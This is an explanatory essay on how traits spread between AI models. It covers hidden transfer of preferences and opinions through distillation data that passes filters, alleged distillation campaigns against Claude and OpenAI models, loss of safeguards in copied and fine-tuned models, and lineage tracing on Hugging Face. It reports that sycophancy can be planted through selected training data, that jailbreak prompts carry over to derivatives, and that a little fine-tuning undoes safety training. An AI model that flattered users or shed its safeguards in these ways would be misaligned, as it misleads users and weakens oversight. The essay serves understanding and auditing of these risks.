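Tang and colleagues ran many more trials and detected a small effect even when the teacher and student had different starting weights. Among Pythia students that started from the same model as their teacher, 97% developed a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical increase among those was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, 19% beat every control, far more than chance would produce, but the typical increase was only 0.8 points. Some of the strongest cases came after long training that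 also damaged the student's general use of language. When only the starting weights differed, 16% beat every control, with a typical increase of 1.9 points. Tang and colleagues had to pretrain their own models for that test because the published Pythia variants meant to differ only in their starting weights turned out to share them.

Belonging to the same family mattered much less when students learned from probabilities. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in the main comparison students from the teacher's own family had no consistent advantage. This transfer is easier to explain. A teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places where it would never write the word, and the student copies that directly. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia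 model to a larger one.

### Opinions in ordinary prose

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used ordinary questions, such as requests to explain a term or write a message of sympathy, instead of lists of numbers, which are an odd thing to distil. They told a teacher, either Google's Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, to answer concisely and to feel warmly towards the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. They then searched the answers for about 100 patterns, which for the UK included "British", "Parliament" and "sterling". They also told another model about the scheme, had it rate every answer three times, and dropped any answer in which it detected the sentiment.

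The opinion usually transferred anyway, including to students from other model families. In one test with a Gemma 3 teacher, the pro-Reagan data succeeded on 96% of test questions with a Qwen student, 74% with a Llama student and 6% with a student from Google's newer Gemma 4. The figures for Catholicism with the same students were 12%, 40% and 38%. Students trained on clean answers scored zero. Having another model paraphrase every answer only reduced the effect. For example, the share of a GPT-4.1 student's replies that named Catholicism fell from 64% to 44%.

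Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations in pretraining between subtle word choices and particular subjects. Some answers that a stricter filter later removed from the pro-UK data make this plausible. One began "Oh, love, how dreadful", and another listed bin liners among things people forget to buy for a party. Any model with enough English text in its pretraining could connect such phrases with Britain, but there is no common cultural association between the number 87 and owls. Open-ended questions, which give the teacher more choice of words, passed on the opinion much better than narrower ones.

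Flattery can also pass between model families when one model only selects the training data for another. Hu and colleagues started from 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers and used a small OLMo model to pick the 25,000 pairs that best matched an instruction to be extremely sycophantic. They fine-tuned five models on this selection, four of them unrelated to the OLMo model. All five became more likely to change their answers to suit the user's beliefs than they were before training or after training on a random selection.

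### Which traits pass between rivals

These experiments allow a rough estimate of heritability. Hu and colleagues found that a Qwen model told to love an animal names that animal about 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues' Qwen students named owls 30.7% of the time, up from 1.1% before training. If their teachers also named the animal they were told to love about 98% of the time, the students inherited about 30% of the difference between the teacher and an ordinary Qwen model. The same calculation gives about 5% for cats and 49% for whales, and roughly zero when the teacher and student come from different model families.

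If each student became the next teacher and passed on 30% of what it had inherited, the third student would keep less than 3% of the original difference, whereas copying the weights preserves practically all of it. Hidden traits could therefore persist through a long line of distilled models only if something kept renewing them, such as a developer who preferred the models that had them.

A lab that distils a rival with a different base model can expect its student to inherit what the rival's text shows. This includes skills, if the student's base model is strong enough to use them, and answering habits such as being brief, writing out the working or agreeing with the user. The lab has some control over the result because it chooses the questions. Essays and personal advice, for example, can reveal far more of the rival's opinions than short arithmetic answers. Experiments on hidden transmission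 have mostly used simple preferences, and little is known about how complicated dispositions such as honesty are passed on.

Traits may also pass more easily in one direction than the other. When Tang and colleagues trained models on other models' probabilities, their smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one they tried, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. So even if company A's model readily takes on the traits of company B's, B's may not take on those of A's.

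When a teacher and student start from the same model, passing on one trait can also pass on related ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers 30 traits in such pairs and reports systematic transmission among related traits. A lab that tested a student only for the trait it was worried about could miss a related one.

A model's family here depends on its base model, whichever company owns the product. Two start-ups that fine-tune the same open-weight model have closely related products, even if neither has seen the other's weights. If one trained its model on the other's outputs, that model could inherit a trait from data that looked like noise. This would be much less likely with outputs from a better-known model in a different family.

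## How far rival labs train on each other's outputs

Nobody outside the AI labs knows how much of their training data comes from rivals' models. Labs keep their training methods secret, and a lab that distils an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no trace for the model's maker to find. A company that sells access to a closed model at least sees the questions it receives, so most of the public evidence comes from American companies that accuse Chinese competitors of copying them.

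### What the American companies allege

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American labs. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI added that Chinese companies had gone from just collecting a model's worked reasoning to also generating synthetic data, cleaning it on a large scale and training their models on preferences between answers. Google complained the same day about a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

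On 23 February, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi models) | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
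| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic's figures grew over the summer. In June, the company told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude since April. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed campaigns to seven labs based in China and gave figures for five of them.

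| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (GLM models) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

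An exchange with Claude does not necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers to those customers as their own models' work, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Several labs had Claude grade other models' answers or write practice tasks, so Claude may have influenced how they train their models as well as supplying text to imitate.

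### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in being believed because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that Chinese labs' fast progress does not show that the limits have failed, because the progress depends partly on copying.

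Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence from technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check those records. Even perfect records would not show what a lab did with the answers or how much its model improved as a result.

OpenAI has published less evidence. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and links people associated with Moonshot to the core of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The campaign was also much smaller than those Anthropic describes. It involved about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily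 successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

The US government has backed the companies' claims. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad), and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. This is the strongest public claim about how much copying matters. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

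Most of the accused companies have said little. None of the six answered questions about the agencies' advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Moonshot did deny in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has since accused SenseTime, too, of training on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors.

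Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard, since they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The companies' own conduct is a good reason to question their moral complaint, but it has no bearing on whether the copying happened.

### How much the copying explains

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to trace the effects of copying. Moonshot unveiled the model on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop it. Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source because the two models launched so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Others stressed the lack of evidence and K3's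 own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Anthropic's September report gives the Fable claim little support. Anthropic says only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the Fable attempt it describes was by Zhipu. In a ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic, most requests went to Anthropic's Opus models.

Yet K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian-language news report. A student can outdo its teacher somewhat, because its developer keeps only the teacher's good answers. But when a student beats its supposed teacher, much of its ability probably comes from its developer's own work or from other teachers.

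The number of exchanges does not show how much a lab gained, either. DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 samples to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, more than five times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to the company in February. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about sixteen times DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. But the *s1* experiment needed only 1,000 examples for a large gain. Anthropic says distillation brought significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, though it gives no figures. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions against the labs, but accepts that the benefit of any one campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside".

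### Evidence from the models themselves

Outsiders can also look for signs of copying in a finished model. Soon after K3's launch, a screenshot circulated of the model calling itself Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

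A model that gives a rival's name has probably seen the rival's text, but it may not have got it by distillation. Many conversations with Claude and ChatGPT are online, and a lab that collects web pages will pick some of them up. Anthropic's later allegation suggests another explanation. If Moonshot was passing some customers' questions to Claude, a person who thought they were talking to Kimi may have been talking to Claude. Greenblatt published his analysis before Moonshot had released K3's weights, so he could not rule this out by running the model himself.

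*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, a 2025 preprint, measures how similar a student model's responses are to its teacher's and how consistently the student describes its own identity. Larger students resembled their teachers more. Similar responses don't prove that one lab trained on another's outputs, because both labs may train on the same public data or pay the same contractors for ratings.

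In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) address this ambiguity with a statistical test. The auditor trains two sets of "shadow" models, one on the teacher's written reasoning and the other only on reference answers, then measures how well each shadow model and the suspect model predict the teacher's reasoning. If the suspect predicts it far better than the shadow models trained only on answers, it was probably distilled. With a small Qwen teacher and smaller Llama suspects, the test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, at which it should wrongly flag about one undistilled model in 50.

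The test would be harder to use on Kimi K3. An auditor would need Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides, and shadow models that resemble a system with 2.8 trillion parameters. A positive result would show only that distillation took place, not how much of K3's ability came from it.

### What the copiers wanted

If Anthropic's account is right, the labs were selective, mostly seeking reasoning, coding and tool use, which businesses pay for and public benchmarks measure. They also copied from the best model available, which is a form of success-biased copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That switch was very fast, although MiniMax would still have needed time to train on the answers.

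Copying coding answers probably passes on few of the teacher's opinions. Training on ordinary customers' conversations, as has been alleged, could pass on much more of Claude's manner, because those conversations cover anything people ask about.

Distillation can make two models less alike. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders without breaking censorship rules, probably to train its own models to steer users away from such topics. If so, Claude's outputs would have helped give DeepSeek's models a trait that Anthropic did not want Claude to have.

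### Whether safeguards are lost in the copy

Anthropic said in February that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". This is plausible. Some safeguards are separate programs that check a model's conversations, and a student model trained on its answers does not acquire them. Others are trained habits, such as refusing to help build a weapon. A student could learn to refuse if its training data contained refusals, but a lab that wants to improve its model's coding has little reason to include any.

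Anthropic also says its own research found that a distilled model could help people acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects. Better general reasoning would explain this, but Anthropic is the company whose models were copied, and it published only its conclusion.

Whether a distilled model lacks its teacher's safeguards also depends on the lab that trains it. DeepSeek can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, just as it trains it to avoid censored topics. But a distilled model starts with much of its teacher's ability and few of its restraints, so someone has to restore the restraints. If no one does, copying alone makes the average model on the market less guarded, even if no customer prefers unguarded models.

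### Attempts to slow the copying

Most leading providers of closed models forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, but these terms are hard to enforce against a company abroad that denies breaking them. Since April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On 23 April, Kratsios accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memorandum, NSTM-4. The White House promised to share what it knew with American companies and help them coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

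The threats have since grown. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider using sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. By September, China was warning of countermeasures if America tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

The three agencies' advisory recommends that companies secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that honest customers who are wrongly suspected would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing.

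Anthropic has also made its models harder to learn from. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and in October the company reported that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%.

### What a working barrier would do

Cutting the data by 99% need not cut the imitation rate by 99%. One per cent of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models.

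Safeguards on one company's models may also just send copiers elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and a rival American model that it thought were less protected. Martindale reports that direct copying may be simple enough to stop, but that the trade in other people's saved conversations is harder to stop.

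Suppose a barrier to distillation worked, and labs closed only 30% of their gap to the leader each round instead of half. In the earlier model of imitation, with innovation adding a variance of 100 per round, the variance just after innovation would settle at about 196 instead of 133. Customers' choices would then add about 2.0 points to the average per round instead of 1.3, but copying the leader would add 4.2 instead of 5.8. Competition between labs would matter more, and both good methods and hidden flaws would spread more slowly. These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how much of the imitation rate comes from distilling closed models, since a lab that loses access to Claude can still learn from any open-weight model.

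## Inheritance among models built from open weights

A lab that loses access to a rival's closed model can still build on an open-weight one. Models built this way start with all of their parent's weights, which makes them the closest thing AI has to offspring. Hugging Face's public records let researchers check Lewontin's conditions on real models instead of simulated ones.

### Family trees from public records

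Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg collected the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Each model's metadata lists details such as its licence, task and supported languages, and can name the model that the developer started from. The researchers traced these links from child to parent to assemble family trees, a few of them nearly 40 generations deep.

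They measured resemblance by treating a model's metadata as its DNA. They counted the terms in the metadata and gave more weight to rare ones, so sharing an unusual language counts for more than sharing English. This turns each model into a long list of numbers. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.

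For this analysis, the researchers followed only fine-tuning, because merged models have several parents, and adapters and quantized copies rarely have descendants. They compared a sample of model pairs instead of all of them, since a single model with 500 children produces 124,750 pairs of siblings.

Members of the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. This also held for five other measures of similarity, some based on the models' documentation. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is not what biologists would expect of organisms that reproduce asexually with random mutations.

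### Why siblings can be closer than parent and child

Suppose a parent model has 20 traits and each child changes two of them at random. Each child shares 18 traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about 16, because they usually change different traits. If instead fine-tuning always changes the same five traits in the same way, and each child also changes one other trait at random, each child shares only 14 traits with its parent, but two siblings usually share 18.

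We can write a child model as its parent plus a change *d* that all the siblings share, plus an individual change with an average squared size of *σ*². The average squared distance is then *d*² + *σ*² between parent and child, and 2*σ*² between siblings. Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent when *d*² is greater than *σ*², that is, when the shared change is larger than the individual ones.

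Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations among these models are fast and have a consistent direction. Some of this pattern may come from record-keeping, because sibling models carry a label naming their parent that the parent itself doesn't have. Developers who use the same fine-tuning software may also get the same labels automatically.

### Changes in licences, languages and documentation

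In about 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs with recorded licences, the child's licence differed from the parent's, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The 20 most common licences can be arranged in a single order so that 84% of the changes run the same way along it. If the changes had been random, no order would have fitted many more than half of them. Google's Gemma licence comes first in the order, and derivatives of Gemma models most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, although the Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms.

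Base models tend to list many languages, while their children list one or a few, usually including English. A parent's documentation is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have documentation labeled as automatically generated.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. If so, the pressures mainly affect what developers change when they make a derivative. The second term of the Price equation covers differences between parent and child, so these trends could occur even if every model had the same number of children. To show that selection favours permissive licences, researchers would have to find that these licences cause models to leave more descendants.

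The study's main limit is that its traits are labels rather than behaviour. A developer can relabel a Gemma derivative as Apache 2.0 without changing its weights, and a model labelled as English-only may still answer in French. The trees also include only the links that developers recorded. Two sizes of the same company's model, which probably share a training recipe, count as separate families.

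### Recovering ancestry from the weights

Many developers do not record where their models came from. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, examined more than 800,000 Hugging Face models. About 36% had no documentation, and about 35% of the rest had documentation that did not usefully identify the model they came from, so about 60% of all the models lacked information about their heritage. Even informative pages often named only the original base model, so Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen estimate that fewer than half named the direct parent. That would leave at most about a fifth of all the models with a documented parent.

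Horwitz and colleagues worked out models' ancestry from their weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so close relatives have similar weights. In a test tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent–child links between them.

Distance alone can't show which of two related models is the parent. To work that out, the researchers used kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a set of numbers has more extreme values. They found that extreme weights become more common during pretraining and less common during fine-tuning. If two fine-tuned models are neighbours in a tree, the one with more extreme weights is therefore probably the parent. An algorithm then looks for the tree with the shortest total distance, with a penalty for links that seem to point the wrong way.

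Researchers tested a method for recovering the links between models and their ancestors on more than 500 models, mostly for recognising images. They knew the ancestry of these models because they had fine-tuned them. When all the models in a group used the same kind of fine-tuning, the method recovered 94% to 100% of the links, compared with roughly 5% for random guessing. It did somewhat worse when the group mixed different kinds. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got one link wrong.

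Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an image model, changing only the random seed. In every case, the siblings' weights were further from each other than from the parent's. Laufer and colleagues found the opposite in metadata.

LoRA, a common kind of adapter, helps to explain this. It keeps the parent's weights fixed and adds a change to each layer that combines a limited number of independent patterns. If the limit is 16, a child differs from its parent by at most 16 patterns per layer, but two siblings can differ by up to 32, because each has its own 16. Siblings can therefore share most of the changes in their labels even when most of the changes to their weights are individual.

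*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, by Sota Ogawa and colleagues, describes a method that identifies a model's parent using only the probabilities that models assign to given pieces of text, without access to their weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and the model's children inherit some of that increase. If model A was trained on maths problems, and model B assigns high probabilities both to those problems and to a set of summaries to which A assigns low probabilities, then B is probably A's child. In 25 small lineage trees that the researchers built, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, against 17% or less for guessing.

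### What survives further training

Ogawa and colleagues also tested what a model retained from its ancestors' training after it was fine-tuned on a different task. In 22 of 24 cases, the model assigned a higher probability to its ancestors' training examples than the original base model did. With new examples of the same tasks, it did so in only 11 of 24 cases, about what we would expect by chance. The models had retained traces of particular examples more reliably than general ability at the tasks.

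Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, measured how similarity between related models declines over four generations. They combined each descendant's responses with an estimate of what fine-tuning had changed, then compared the result with the ancestor's responses. In families of image classifiers, similarity scores were typically 0.83 to 0.88 between a model and its parent, 0.54 to 0.57 between a model and its grandparent, 0.39 to 0.45 between a model and its great-grandparent, and below 0.20 between unrelated models. These scores aren't heritabilities, and Shang and colleagues had trained their measure to tell direct parents from all other models, which probably exaggerated the drop after the first generation.

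Weaknesses can also survive fine-tuning. Ogawa and colleagues cite research by Yixin Tan and others, who found that prompts designed to get past a pretrained model's safeguards work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed on unrelated models do. An attacker can therefore study a public base model to prepare attacks on a private product built from it.

Safety training seems to be more fragile. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training on ten harmful examples undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened it, though less. Some developers remove safety training on purpose. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), developers uploaded between 879 and 1,077 models altered this way to Hugging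 Face each month in early 2026.

As with distillation, fine-tuning can make safeguards rarer without any selection against them, if they are easier to lose than to regain. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of fine-tuning runs on models with safeguards destroy them, 1% of runs on models without safeguards restore them, and every model has the same number of successors. Starting from a base model with safeguards, about 78% of models would still have them after five generations, and about 17% would in the long run. In practice the share may never fall that low, because developers keep starting again from new base models that have been through safety training.

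### Models with several parents

Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, though they found merges to be much rarer than other derivatives.

The simplest method is to average the weights. If fine-tuning changed the weights of one copy of a base model by *a* and those of another copy by *b*, their average is the base model plus (*a* + *b*)/2. The merged model keeps everything the parents have in common and half of what each learned separately. Jenkin thought this kind of blending would dilute a rare improvement.

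Another method avoids the dilution by adding both changes, *a* and *b*, to the base model in full. Shang and colleagues describe earlier research showing that adding such a change can improve a model on the corresponding task, while subtracting it can make the model forget that task. A developer can combine skills from two lineages this way, which the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market could not do. The two changes may still interfere with each other.

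A model made by averaging two parents' weights equally may still be much more similar to one parent than to the other. Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of unrelated image models and then fine-tuned the results. The descendants of one pair had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with one parent's weights and only 0.19 with the other's, as we would expect if the first parent's weights were about five times as large. The researchers still identified both parents of every merged model in this small test, so merging does not necessarily make ancestry untraceable.

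Averaging weights mostly makes sense within a family of models descended from the same base model. Separately pretrained networks may store the same ability in different places, so averaging their weights can lose it. Merging therefore mixes traits far more within families than between them, much as most animals breed only within their own species.

### Which families leave the most descendants

Success among open models is extremely unequal. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, says that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads. Even among the 3,000 most-downloaded models, the top ten took 24.8% of that group's downloads in July 2026 and the top 100 took 53.4%, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

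Downloads are an unreliable measure of fitness. Longpre and colleagues point out that some software automatically downloads OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses, to test itself. To reduce this problem, they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. By that measure, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their early dominance. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from about 20% to more than half by 2025, even when downloads of derived models were credited to their base models. Longpre and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek and Qwen might start a new period of concentration.

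By 2026, Alibaba's Qwen led in derivatives, in downloads (Fortune, 2026) and in scientific papers that use a single family of models (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times the number for all of Meta's models.

| | Qwen | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 151,448 | 82,506 | About 58,000 |
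| Downloads | Over 3 billion in six months | 418 million in 2026 | 227 million in 2026 |
| Share of single-family papers | 22.0% | 1.9% (Gemma) | 8.6% (Llama) |

Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its models, about twice Hugging Face's figure. These totals depend on what counts as a derivative. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people have only converted to run on their own computers.

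Developers added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's report. Although the exact total is uncertain, this means at least a quarter of all Qwen derivatives were less than eight months old.

### Whether success depends on a model's traits

Differences in success amount to selection only if inherited traits help cause them. Quality is the most obvious candidate, but better models are often not more popular. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes limited adoption of strong models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot. It also suggests that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models could give America the smartest open models in 2026 yet be used far less than Qwen.

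Convenience seems to strongly influence which models people use. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire. One family of models without safety training powers 30% of the applications that *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identifies, mainly because a popular tool for running models offers it by default. The number of applications depended more on how easy the models were to get than on how many models there were.

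A model can attract many derivatives without a famous maker. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to run and fine-tune. Models from individuals and from organisations with no clear national base receive about half of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). Alibaba's reputation may still help Qwen, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other possible causes, such as the number of models in the family and their licence terms. A better test would compare families that are equally capable but have different licences or makers.

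Developers who prefer small models are selecting for a trait that most derivatives inherit, because size is a property of the weights. Licences and reputations belong to the product line, but they can still affect which weights spread. Hidden traits then spread with the weights, as they do when labs copy a rival's methods wholesale. If developers choose a Qwen model for its size or licence, its political leanings, tendency to flatter and vulnerability to particular attacks will also become more common, except where fine-tuning removes them.

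## How training methods spread through papers and staff moves

A lab can adopt a rival's training recipe by reading a paper, running published code, buying data from a company that also supplies the rival, or hiring the rival's former staff. It doesn't need the rival's weights or to train on its model's answers. Sometimes learning that an approach works is enough. Reasoning models spread from one lab to most of the industry in about five months, and several of these routes probably contributed.

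### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems in that year's AIME mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning and published graphs in which o1's score rose steadily with the computing power used for that training and with the time the model spent on each problem.

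OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm, the training questions or how it rewarded answers. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on the reasoning.

The announcement was still useful to rivals. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for improving its models, only one of which will work, and can test one at a time. It will need five or six tests on average to find the right one. If a competitor reveals which idea works, the lab needs only one test, even without instructions.

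Rivals also already had most of the methods they needed. OpenAI researchers had published PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in 2017. PPO takes a lot of memory because it uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published GRPO, a variant that needs less memory because it compares several answers to the same question instead of using a second network.

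In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company describes having its model write 16 answers to each question and giving answer *i* the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward. If we ignore a reward for correct formatting, *r*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that question.

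DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It had first trained a version called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. R1-Zero began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had given it examples of this. DeepSeek concluded that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power matter more than large amounts of human-written reasoning.

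| | OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek's R1 |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | Public | Public |
| Algorithm and rewards | Private | Public |
| Detailed settings | Private | Public in a later, longer version of the paper |
| Training questions | Private | Described but not released |
| Full reasoning text | Private | Public |
| Weights | Private | Public |

DeepSeek seems to have worked out for itself much of what OpenAI had kept private, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how similar their training methods are. Moonshot announced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. Kimi k1.5 was trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm but also rewarded for correct final answers, and neither company could have got the idea from the other's paper. DeepSeek may have had some indirect help from OpenAI's models. It reports that some web pages in its pretraining data contained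 many answers those models had written, but says it did not include these answers on purpose.

xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models within about five weeks of R1. The research organisation Epoch AI dates xAI's Grok-3 mini to 19 February 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 24 February. Five weeks is probably too little time to plan, train and test such a model, so both labs had most likely started before they could read DeepSeek's paper. The paper probably mattered more to universities and smaller companies, which were less likely to work out the method alone. In August, OpenAI released its own open-weight reasoning models.

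### What the papers left out

People who follow a published recipe do not always get the published result. In *DAPO* (2025), Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had both concealed key details. When they applied GRPO to a Qwen base model, it scored about 30% on the AIME, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same model. They made several changes to the algorithm, reached 50%, and published their code and data. Alchian expected some imitators to outdo the original, and here the imitators' failure to match it led them to the improvements.

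A lab that copied GRPO before DeepSeek added some of the details could have used a different recipe without realising it. One of those details was the limit on how far one round of training can raise the probability of any token. The usual setting in PPO, which a lab might have kept, allows an increase of 20%, but DeepSeek's allowed an elevenfold increase. DeepSeek warns that a low limit stops the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

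The unpublished part of a training recipe is much like Nelson and Winter's routines, which outsiders find hard to copy. An imitating lab can adopt the published part almost immediately but has to rediscover the rest, so publication speeds up imitation less than it appears to.

Shared suppliers may pass on some of what papers leave out. Labs buy expert answers, ratings and practice tasks from the same few contractors, and a contractor can learn from one customer which tasks are worth offering to another. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest contractors. Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using Scale, and that Meta's competitors feared that using it would expose their research priorities to Meta.

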